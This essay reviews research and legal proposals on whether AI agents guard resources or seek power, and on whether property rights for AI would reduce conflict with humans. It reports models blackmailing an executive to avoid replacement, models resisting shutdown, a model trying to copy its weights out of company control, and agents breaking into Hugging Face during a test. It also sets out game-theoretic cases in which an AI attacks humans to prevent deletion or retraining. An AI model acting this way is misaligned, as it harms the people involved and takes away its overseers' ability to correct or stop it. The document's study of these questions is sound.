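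An agent that attacked a neighbor with fewer arms was certain to win. Each side lost as many arms as the defender had, and the attacker took one unit of industry for each unit of arms it had left. For example, an attacker with 12 units of arms could take 7 units of industry from a defender with 5 units of arms, but only 3 from a defender with 9. A defender with 12 would be safe. In the earlier models' terms, conflict effectiveness is at its maximum here.

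When agents could see what their neighbors held, they could pick out poorly armed ones, and they attacked almost three times as often. The average survival rate stayed at 55 percent. The models predict that thieves will respond this way, but the figures don't show how the potential victims responded.

Bhandary and colleagues also let agents announce whom they would attack next. Even without permission to lie, agents didn't do what they had announced 44 percent of the time. Usually they threatened an attack and didn't carry it out, or attacked someone else. They broke promises of peace at most about 2 percent of the time. An empty threat can protect property with little effort, but the measure doesn't distinguish bluffs from changes of plan, and agents saw their neighbors' new holdings between announcing and acting.

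In a smaller experiment, some agents' prompts included how much of the shared environment was left. When it was plentiful, these agents preserved 57 percent of it, compared with 73 percent for agents without this information. When it was scarce, the informed agents made about a fifth fewer attacks, but the environment still ran out in every run. With five runs per condition, this is only weak evidence that agents adjust their use of a resource to how endangered it is. The threat was also depletion, not theft.

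Simple programs with fixed habits of building and attacking could reproduce the overall trends in many of these runs, though not the effects of changing the prompt, so similar totals can arise without any reasoning about threats. The paper does not report what share of their industry the agents used for arms, or whether they armed more after an attack. Its authors could probably calculate both from the holdings they stored for each turn of each run.

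### Overuse, hoarding and prompt wording

Other simulations deal more closely with how agents consume resources. In *The Energy Society* (2026), agents stop operating once they have used up a budget of tokens, the pieces of text that a language model produces, so longer answers make an agent stop sooner. *Draining the Energy Commons* (2026) studies groups that overuse a shared energy supply, and cites GovSim, an earlier simulation in which most groups of agents failed to preserve a renewable resource.

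Overuse of the shared pool in GovSim resembles the rush to consume insecure property, since whatever one agent leaves another can take. But *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026) attributes most of the failures in GovSim to an inability to reason about the long-term consequences of extraction. An agent that doesn't foresee depletion will overuse a pool even if nobody threatens it. The paper also gives one agent the right to take everything left in the pool, a direct form of expropriation that it says earlier simulations with language models lacked.

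A simulation's rules can also prevent agents from saving resources. In *TerraLingua* (2026), agents eat food as soon as they reach it, so they have no stored food to protect. One agent announced that it would defend itself if necessary, but that is not evidence that it would give up resources to do so.

In *Why Are We Moral?* (2025), the prompt told some agents to care about their own survival and reproduction but did not tell them to attack one another. One of them decided that another agent of the same type was its most dangerous competitor and attacked it preemptively. The attacker had no enemies of its own type before this, and it attacked repeatedly even though the victim never fought back. This left the attacker isolated, and a coalition of other agents eliminated it. The agent went beyond its instructions, but the prompt's emphasis on reproductive success may have encouraged the attack.

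Emergence AI, a New York company, drew press attention in May 2026 for simulating five towns of ten agents each. According to Fortune (2026), the town run by Claude had no crime in 15 days, while Grok's agents committed 183 crimes and died out within four days. The company ran each town only once, so chance may explain some of the difference. Yellow's *Researchers Let AI Models Run Simulated Societies* reports that the towns' laws banned hoarding as well as theft, so an agent that saved for a bad day could have been breaking the law.

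All these worlds are simpler than an office or a market. *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies* (2026) makes the same criticism of economic simulations with language models, which often involve only two agents and a fixed way of interacting.

### Threats of replacement and shutdown

In 2025, Anthropic, which develops Claude, tested how models respond to the prospect of replacement. In *Agentic Misalignment*, Lynch and colleagues gave models the role of an email assistant at a fictional company. In one scenario, the assistant learned that an executive planned to replace it and was having an affair. Several leading models tried to blackmail him in most runs.

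*Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026), a survey study, uses text from Anthropic's account as material for its participants. According to that text, models from every major developer tested were willing to do harm in at least some cases, but Anthropic knew of no such case outside experiments.

In some versions, the instructions also gave the model a goal that the company's new plans would frustrate, so blackmail could serve both that goal and the model's survival. Lynch and colleagues therefore tested models with the threat of replacement but no conflict over goals, and many still used blackmail. That weakens the explanation that they were only following instructions. Role-play is harder to rule out, because the affair had no other purpose in the story and a model trained on fiction may treat such a detail as a cue.

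The models may also have suspected a test. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the executive far more often when it said the situation was real than when it said the situation was a test. This makes it less likely that the model was playing along with the researchers, though it could have said the situation was real as part of the role.

In a 2025 test by Schlatter and colleagues, a model worked through a series of simple problems and learned partway that asking for the next one would cause its own shutdown. The researchers counted it as resisting if it still managed to answer later problems. The rate of resistance ranged from almost zero to almost 100 percent, depending on the model and the prompt. It varied with how clearly the prompt told the model to allow the shutdown and how strongly the wording evoked self-preservation.

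The model's task was to solve the problems, so it might have resisted shutdown only to finish them. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) accepts that some leading systems may resist shutdown in some situations, but argues that most of the results for twelve of the tested models might count against widespread resistance.

Both experiments provide evidence about self-preservation but not about guarding assets, because the agents had no stock that they could use up early or pay to keep. Resisting shutdown and guarding a budget need not occur together, since an agent might resist shutdown and still spend its whole budget on the first day.

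Agents can also act drastically for reasons unrelated to keeping resources. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a test of their hacking skills broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. About 700 agents took part. METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, investigated and judged that the agents' main motive seemed to be understanding how the test's scorer worked.

### The missing test

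None of these experiments lets an agent choose between consuming threatened property and spending resources to protect it. A search of research up to October 2026 found no study that does, though one may exist. The table compares the three simulations in which agents most clearly had something of their own to lose.

| Experiment | What others could take | How an agent could protect itself | Could it benefit from consuming its holding sooner? |
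|---|---|---|---|
| Dai and colleagues | Food and land | Fight the robber or submit to it | No, it ate a fixed amount each day |
| Masumori and Ikegami, two-agent test | Energy | Kill the other agent or move away | No, using energy only brought death closer |
| Bhandary and colleagues | Industry | Build arms or attack first | No, industry could only build more industry or arms |

The archive job could be the missing test. One group of agents would face the original choice among finishing the smaller job tonight, waiting unprotected, and paying for a reservation. In a comparison group, the reservation would cost the same but would not lower the risk. An agent that responds to incentives should buy the reservation in the first group and start work tonight in the comparison group. If it bought the reservation in both, it would probably be copying what careful people do in stories or following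 a hint in the prompt.

The number of hours the agent will give up for the reservation could show whether it values the credit for its own sake. If it regularly gave up 400 hours, well above the 333 at which the reservation stops being worthwhile, it would be sacrificing pages to keep its credit.

The experimenters could also vary whether the credit is at risk from a hardware fault, a claim by another team, or withdrawal by the firm. If the three losses are equally likely, the expected number of pages is the same in each case, so an agent that gave up more to stop the firm than to prevent the fault would be responding to the firm's control and not just to the loss.

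A test for power-seeking could let the agent choose between the reservation and authority over the other teams' claims, at the same price and with the same effect on its risk. Consistently choosing authority would be much stronger evidence of power-seeking than attacking when that is the only defense available.

The wording would need as much care as the payoffs. The prompt should avoid words such as "die" and "steal," and one version should state that leaving the job unfinished is acceptable. The choice could come up in the middle of ordinary work so that the agent is less likely to recognize a test. Six trials per condition would be far too few, since reliably detecting a rise from 50 to 70 percent in the share of agents that buy protection would require about 90 trials in each group.

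## Would legally secure holdings make AI agents less inclined to seek power?

An agent that guards its resources because somebody might take them would have less reason to do so if the threat disappeared. Urban families in Peru kept fewer people at home to guard their plots once they had titles. Several lawyers and philosophers similarly propose letting an AI system, or a company it runs, own property and defend it in court. Economists who study conflict have examined how heavily rivals stay armed after they agree to share, which gives some idea of what to expect.

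### Sharing without disarming

Garfinkel and Skaperdas model two equal owners who each divide R units between guns and butter, and assume that a war would leave only a share φ of the pooled butter. Both owners would therefore rather divide the pool than fight over it. If they divide it according to their chances of winning, they avoid the destruction but still spend m/(m + 1) of their resources on guns, because an extra gun increases an owner's share of the pool by as much as it would have increased the chance of winning a war.

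They could instead split the gains from avoiding war. Each owner receives what she could expect from fighting, and they halve the butter that the war would have destroyed. Owner 1's share of the pool is then

φp₁ + (1 − φ)/2.

Only the first term depends on guns, so an extra gun raises her share by only φ times as much as before. It still costs her half a unit of butter, since each owner ends up with half the pool. Setting the gain equal to the cost gives G = φm(R − G), or

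G = φmR/(φm + 1).

If m is 1 and a war would destroy half the butter, each owner puts a third of her resource into guns instead of half. With R at 100, she consumes 66.7 units. She would consume 50 if the owners divided the pool by strength, and could expect only 25 from a war.

Bargaining rules that depend even less on threats reduce arming further. Garfinkel and Skaperdas cite 2002 work in which Anbarci and colleagues compared three such rules. Splitting the surplus led to the most arming, and equal sacrifice led to the least.

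However, no rule removes the option to fight. Suppose the two owners always split the pool equally, however many guns each holds. If war destroys half the butter, an owner who arms against an unarmed rival can seize at most about 100 of the 200 units, which is no better than the half she would get in peace. If war destroys only a fifth, she can seize nearly 160, so her rival needs guns too. Garfinkel and Skaperdas expect diplomacy and shared norms to replace many guns but not all of them.

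### The game between humans and an AI

*AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) applies game theory to humans and an AI of roughly human ability whose goals differ somewhat from ours. It excludes weaker systems, which people can switch off, and systems too strong for humans to threaten.

Under present law, an AI system is property, so its owner may delete or retrain it. The owner will want to if a replacement would be more useful, which gives the system a reason to resist. The police and the government would probably take the owner's side, so the system might have to disable many people besides its owner to protect itself. The owner therefore shares the risk of retaliation with everyone else but keeps the benefit of replacing the system.

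In the model, each side either attacks or leaves the other alone. A human attack includes shutting the AI down or retraining it.

| | AI attacks | AI leaves humans alone |
|---|---|---|
| Humans attack | 1,000 each | Humans 5,000, AI 0 |
| Humans leave the AI alone | Humans 0, AI 5,000 | 3,000 each |

Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does. So both attack and get 1,000 each, although they could have had 3,000 each. Threatening the AI with punishment doesn't help, because it already expects to lose everything.

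The payoffs are invented, and Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that different ones could produce a different game. They assume that attacking is better than having to defend. As Jervis argued about states, the danger is much smaller where defense has the advantage.

### Why a right to exist may not be enough

The most obvious remedy is to give the AI a right not to be deleted or given new goals. Humans could still make it work for them nearly all the time. In Salib and Goldstein's example, an AI that obeys gets 1,500 with this right instead of 0, and humans get 3,500. Obeying is better for the AI than a war in which both sides attack, so both sides keep the peace.

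This peace is odd because it depends on humans continuing to exploit the AI. If they left it alone, it could attack them and get a payoff of 5,000 instead of 3,000.

The peace is also fragile. Suppose a one-sided attack is worth 3,999 instead of 5,000. The AI must get more than 1,000 or it will attack, and humans must keep more than 3,000 or they will prefer to stop exploiting it. Together those amounts exceed 3,999, so no version of the right can satisfy both.

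Such a right is also hard to trust. Whatever it gives the AI comes out of the humans' share, so humans always have a reason to take it back. If they expect the AI to grow stronger, they have a reason to attack it while they can still win.

### Why trade might work better

Salib and Goldstein propose that AIs should be able to make contracts, own property and sue for damages, as corporations can. A contract not to attack would be useless, because after a successful attack there might be no court left to hear the case. But courts can enforce ordinary sales. For example, an AI might design a vaccine in return for computing time to use as it likes. At present, the AI's owner could confiscate it.

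In the model, each side gains 3 units from every sale. After 1,667 sales, each has gained 5,001 units, more than it could get from a one-sided attack. A sale, unlike a right to exist, benefits both sides, so humans have their own reason to keep the system going.

Salib and Goldstein also cite evidence that trading partners fight less, including evidence from Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims have long traded with each other. Garfinkel and Skaperdas are less optimistic about trade in resources whose ownership is disputed. It can lead both sides to arm more, and the extra arms may cost more than the trade is worth. Computing power could be such a resource if an AI and its former owner both claimed it.

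The model makes cooperation look easier than it is. Salib and Goldstein leave out impatience and say that including it would generally just require more rounds of trade. But if each side discounts the next sale by a factor δ, even an endless series of sales is worth only 3/(1 − δ). At a δ of 0.99 that is 300 units, and it exceeds 5,000 only if δ is above 0.9994. How much patience this requires depends on how often they trade. With one sale a day, the threshold is a yearly δ of about 0.80, which many agents might have, but with one sale a year, hardly any agent would be patient enough.

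In the model, an attacker also ends up with 5,000 units in total, no matter how much it earned before. If it could keep its earlier earnings, it would compare the attack only with future sales, and would attack once it expected fewer than 1,667 more sales. An AI that expects a newer AI to take over its customers soon might reach that point even after years of honest trade.

### Companies run by AI

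*How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) proposes giving the property to a company instead of the AI. Humans would own this "algorithmic corporation," or A-corp, and AI agents would run it. It could hold money and computing power, sign contracts and face lawsuits. An agent would need the company's digital certificate to act for the company.

The main purpose of an A-corp is to make somebody accountable. When dozens of copies of several models work together and something goes wrong, it may be impossible to tell which of them did it. An A-corp would connect every certified action to a human owner. It would also let courts penalize the agents in charge, since they need the company's computing power for their own goals and would lose some of it if the company were fined.

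The proposal depends on why the agents guard resources. An A-corp can lose its property, but its managers can reduce that risk by obeying the law, which requires no power over anyone. This works only if courts catch most violations. If they don't, managers may find it easier to protect the company's assets by hiding violations than by avoiding them.

Some guarding would also continue inside the company. Arbel and colleagues expect managers to audit their subordinates and test new copies before trusting them, because an agent with different goals could spend the company's computing power on its own projects. Companies that did not do this would eventually run out of money.

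### An off-switch or a right to continue?

A government can dissolve a corporation, so humans could still stop an A-corp that had legal rights. Alexander and Simon (2026), in *AI Rights with an Off-Switch*, consider the harder case of an AI that the law recognizes as a natural person, whose basic rights no government may revoke. They respond to Yoshua Bengio, Yuval Harari, Mustafa Suleyman and Max Tegmark, who worry that such rights would make it harder to switch off a dangerous system. Alexander and Simon don't think current language models qualify for natural personhood.

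Their solution is to distinguish an off-switch, which suspends the system and stores everything needed to restart it, from a kill-switch, which deletes it permanently. They argue that US law could permit suspension even for an AI with a right to continued existence, much as it permits quarantine and pre-trial detention. Permanent deletion would be much harder to justify.

Suspending an AI instead of deleting it could greatly reduce its incentive to resist. Suppose its future is worth 100 units to it and its yearly discount factor δ is 0.95. It loses all 100 units if it is deleted, but only about 10 if it is suspended for two years and is sure of being restarted. If it thinks the chance of a restart is only 60 percent, it loses about 46. An AI with a deadline may lose everything either way, since it can't finish this week's job if it is off until next year.

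*Against Coercion* (Sekatskaya, 2026) proposes much stronger protection under a "synthetic social contract." Deleting an advanced AI that qualified would be a crime. The AI would own the computing power it needs and its *weights*, the numbers that training adjusts to shape a model's behavior. Nobody could retrain it without its consent. Sekatskaya argues that humanity's ability to turn an AI off is the main reason the AI would try to take over, so an AI whose existence was secure would find a takeover needlessly risky.

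But fear of loss is only one reason to seek power. Legal security removes the defensive reason to take control of other people's computers, but an agent with 1,000 secure hours of computing time still has a reason to want 2,000, because it could translate more pages.

Sekatskaya considers three reasons an AI might stay loyal once it had these rights: it might have come to share human values, other AIs might help to stop a takeover that would endanger them too, and AIs would depend on people to run power grids and make computer chips. This dependence is probably the strongest reason at first, but it weakens as robots take over more of the work. Other AIs would help only if their interests differed from those of the AI attempting the takeover, and Salib and Goldstein expect copies with the same goals to act as a single player. Sekatskaya says that no arrangement can guarantee peace.

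Her version also has a drawback that Alexander and Simon's avoids. If nobody may retrain or delete an AI without its consent, people lose two of their main defenses against a system with bad goals. This creates a security dilemma. An off-switch gives people some protection, but the AI then has to trust them to use it fairly.

### Would an AI believe the promise?

The archive job shows how much trust a deal requires. The agent could finish 600 pages tonight, or wait, possibly spending 100 of its 1,000 hours on a reservation. Suppose the firm promises that nobody will touch the credit. The risk to the credit falls to zero if the firm keeps its promise, but otherwise stays at 45 percent, or 10 percent with the reservation.

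| Chance that the promise holds, in the agent's view | Pages if it waits without a reservation | Pages if it reserves, then waits |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 550 | 810 |
| 25% | 663 | 833 |
| 50% | 775 | 855 |
| 75% | 888 | 878 |
| 100% | 1,000 | 900 |

The agent stops buying protection only if it thinks the promise has at least a 72 percent chance of being kept. If it couldn't buy protection, an 11 percent chance would be enough to make it wait instead of spending the credit tonight. A doubtful promise can therefore stop an agent from rushing to spend its resources without stopping it from guarding them.

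An agent that can't reduce the risk to its holdings has no defensive reason to seek power, whether or not the firm promises to secure them. The promise would lead it to keep 1,000 hours of credit for a week instead of using them up tonight. Security would then leave more resources with an agent that wasn't trying to protect any. The case for secure holdings is strongest for agents that can reduce the risk themselves and whose easiest way to do so is harmful.

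AI rights in general face the same problem of trust. Suppose an AI sells something every day, doesn't discount the future, and expects to lose everything if humans revoke its rights. In Salib and Goldstein's model, trade is worth more to it than a one-sided attack only if the yearly chance of revocation is below about 20 percent. If the AI instead has a yearly discount factor (δ) of 0.95, the limit is about 15 percent.

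The AI's choice also depends on how likely it thinks humans are to attack. Even with contract rights, mutual attack remains an equilibrium, because each side does better to attack if it expects the other to. If peaceful trade is worth 6,000 units to the AI, it should keep trading only if it thinks the chance of a human attack is below one half. If trade is worth 10,000 units, that threshold rises to five sixths.

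Salib and Goldstein think legislation could supply some of this trust. Laws change slowly, and judges and police usually follow them, so a right already in force is harder to withdraw than a company's promise. Passing the law would also show that humans understand what they gain from trade. *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (2025) similarly suggests that a stable legal status could give advanced systems a reason to cooperate.

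Humans may benefit from trading with AIs without needing any particular one. Salib and Goldstein treat all AIs as a single player, so nobody in their model can replace an AI with a better one. Yet they say companies would want to shut an AI down for exactly that purpose. An individual AI could reasonably doubt that people would keep respecting its property after a cheaper competitor arrived, unless the law protected owners who were no longer useful.

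These proposals rest mainly on arguments and models. Sekatskaya cites one relevant experiment, in which Ryan Greenblatt and colleagues told Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus about a new training objective that conflicted with its values. By her account, in one setting the model tried to copy its weights out of the company's control 35 to 80 percent of the time when it had the chance, compared with 0.5 percent when it hadn't been told about the new objective.

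This suggests that a threat to a model's values can increase such behavior, so removing the threat might reduce it. But not mentioning retraining is different from promising not to do it. To test a deal directly, researchers could tell every model about the planned training, then promise some of them that it would not go ahead. They could also vary the evidence that the company keeps its promises. If the promise worked only when the company had a good record, that would be evidence that trust matters, but if it worked equally well regardless of the record, the models might just be responding to reassuring words.

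### Can secure wealth buy power?

An AI with money could buy weapons or political influence, or fund research to make itself more capable. Salib and Goldstein take this objection seriously but argue that an AI's ability to win a war matters less than whether it would gain more from winning than from continued trade.

In one example, a war would destroy a fifth of all resources, and each side would have an even chance of winning the rest. Each side would get 40 percent on average from fighting, so both prefer any peaceful division that gives them more. Trade adds to the benefits of peace, even if the AI becomes better than people at everything. It could still gain by paying humans to maintain its servers while it used its own computing power for more valuable work.

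A shift in power may not lead to war, but it will change the terms of peace. Suppose the AI's wealth raises its chance of winning from 50 to 90 percent. It can now expect 72 percent from a war, and humans 8 percent. If they split the gains from avoiding war equally, as in Garfinkel and Skaperdas's rule, the AI gets 82 percent and humans get 18, so humans lose most of their share without a war.

Humans who saw this coming might prefer to fight early. Suppose there are two periods with 100 units of resources in each, and the AI gains its advantage in the second. If humans settle both times, they get 50 and then 18, for a total of 68. If they fight at the start, they have an even chance of getting 80 in each period, for an expected total of 80.

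Trade can reverse this result by increasing total resources. If the second period's resources grow to 200 units under peace but not after a war, humans get 50 and then 36, or 86 in total, and peace is better. With these numbers, resources have to grow by at least two thirds. Salib and Goldstein say rights that benefit both sides avoid the problem of a rising rival, but the example shows that the benefits have to be large enough and arrive soon enough.

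They would also limit how an AI could turn wealth into power. They oppose giving AIs rights to improve themselves, to copy themselves freely or to keep their activities private. Privacy could hide dangerous new abilities and make it harder for each side to judge the other's strength. The law could also stop protecting an AI's property if the AI used it to increase its ability to harm people.

Such conditions make an AI's holdings somewhat less secure, but this need not defeat the purpose. If the AI can easily tell what the rules require and trusts people to apply them fairly, it can protect its property by following them. Vague or changing rules would be more like a corrupt official whose demands nobody can predict, and the AI would then have more reason to want control over the people who enforce the rules.

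### Whose interests does an AI with money serve?

An AI that values its own money may stop serving the person it works for. This is a *principal-agent problem*, which arises when one party (the agent) acts for another (the principal) but has different interests or better information. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2025) applies this idea to AI agents, using the example of a user who tells an agent to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail website. The user may not know what the agent is doing or which methods it considers acceptable.

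Suppose this agent has its own account and cares only about the balance. One supplier would save the user $10,000. Another would save the user $4,000 and secretly pay the agent $1,000, so the agent chooses the second. An agent that held no money and cared only about the user's profits would choose the first.

The usual remedy is to give the agent a share of the savings. With a 20 percent share, the agent would earn $2,000 by choosing the first supplier and $1,800, including the bribe, by choosing the second. But a larger bribe requires a larger share, and the user has to be able to measure the savings. Kolt warns that incentives, monitoring and enforcement may not work well on AI agents, whose decisions can be hard to interpret and whose speed and scale are unprecedented.

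Salib and Goldstein could reply that their proposal is for AIs whose goals already differ from their owners'. Such an agent would have divided loyalties with or without an account, and under a contract it would at least be paid to do useful work. This is a reasonable defense of property for misaligned AIs, but a poor reason to give an account to a translation agent with no goal beyond its task.

### Agents that hold nothing

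A firm could avoid much of the problem by building agents that own nothing and don't plan far ahead. If the archive agent's credit expired every night, the firm would get 600 pages instead of an expected 810, but it could use any credit left over on other days for something else. The loss may be small for the many jobs that divide easily into short tasks.

Companies want agents that can carry out long projects, which are harder to divide. Salib and Goldstein grant that a law against building dangerous AIs with goals of their own might be wise, but see political and practical obstacles. Alexander and Simon likewise say that plan A might be to ban AI advanced enough to raise the question of personhood, and they call their own proposal plan B.

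It may be unwise to combine property rights with short-sightedness in AI agents. Property rights discourage conflict by giving an AI a future it doesn't want to lose, and a short-sighted agent places little value on that future. If it counts only its next 1,000 sales, trade is worth 3,000 units to it, while a one-sided attack is still worth 5,000. This comparison applies to attacks that bring their gains immediately. A short-sighted agent might be tempted to steal a password, but not to attempt a takeover that would take years to prepare.
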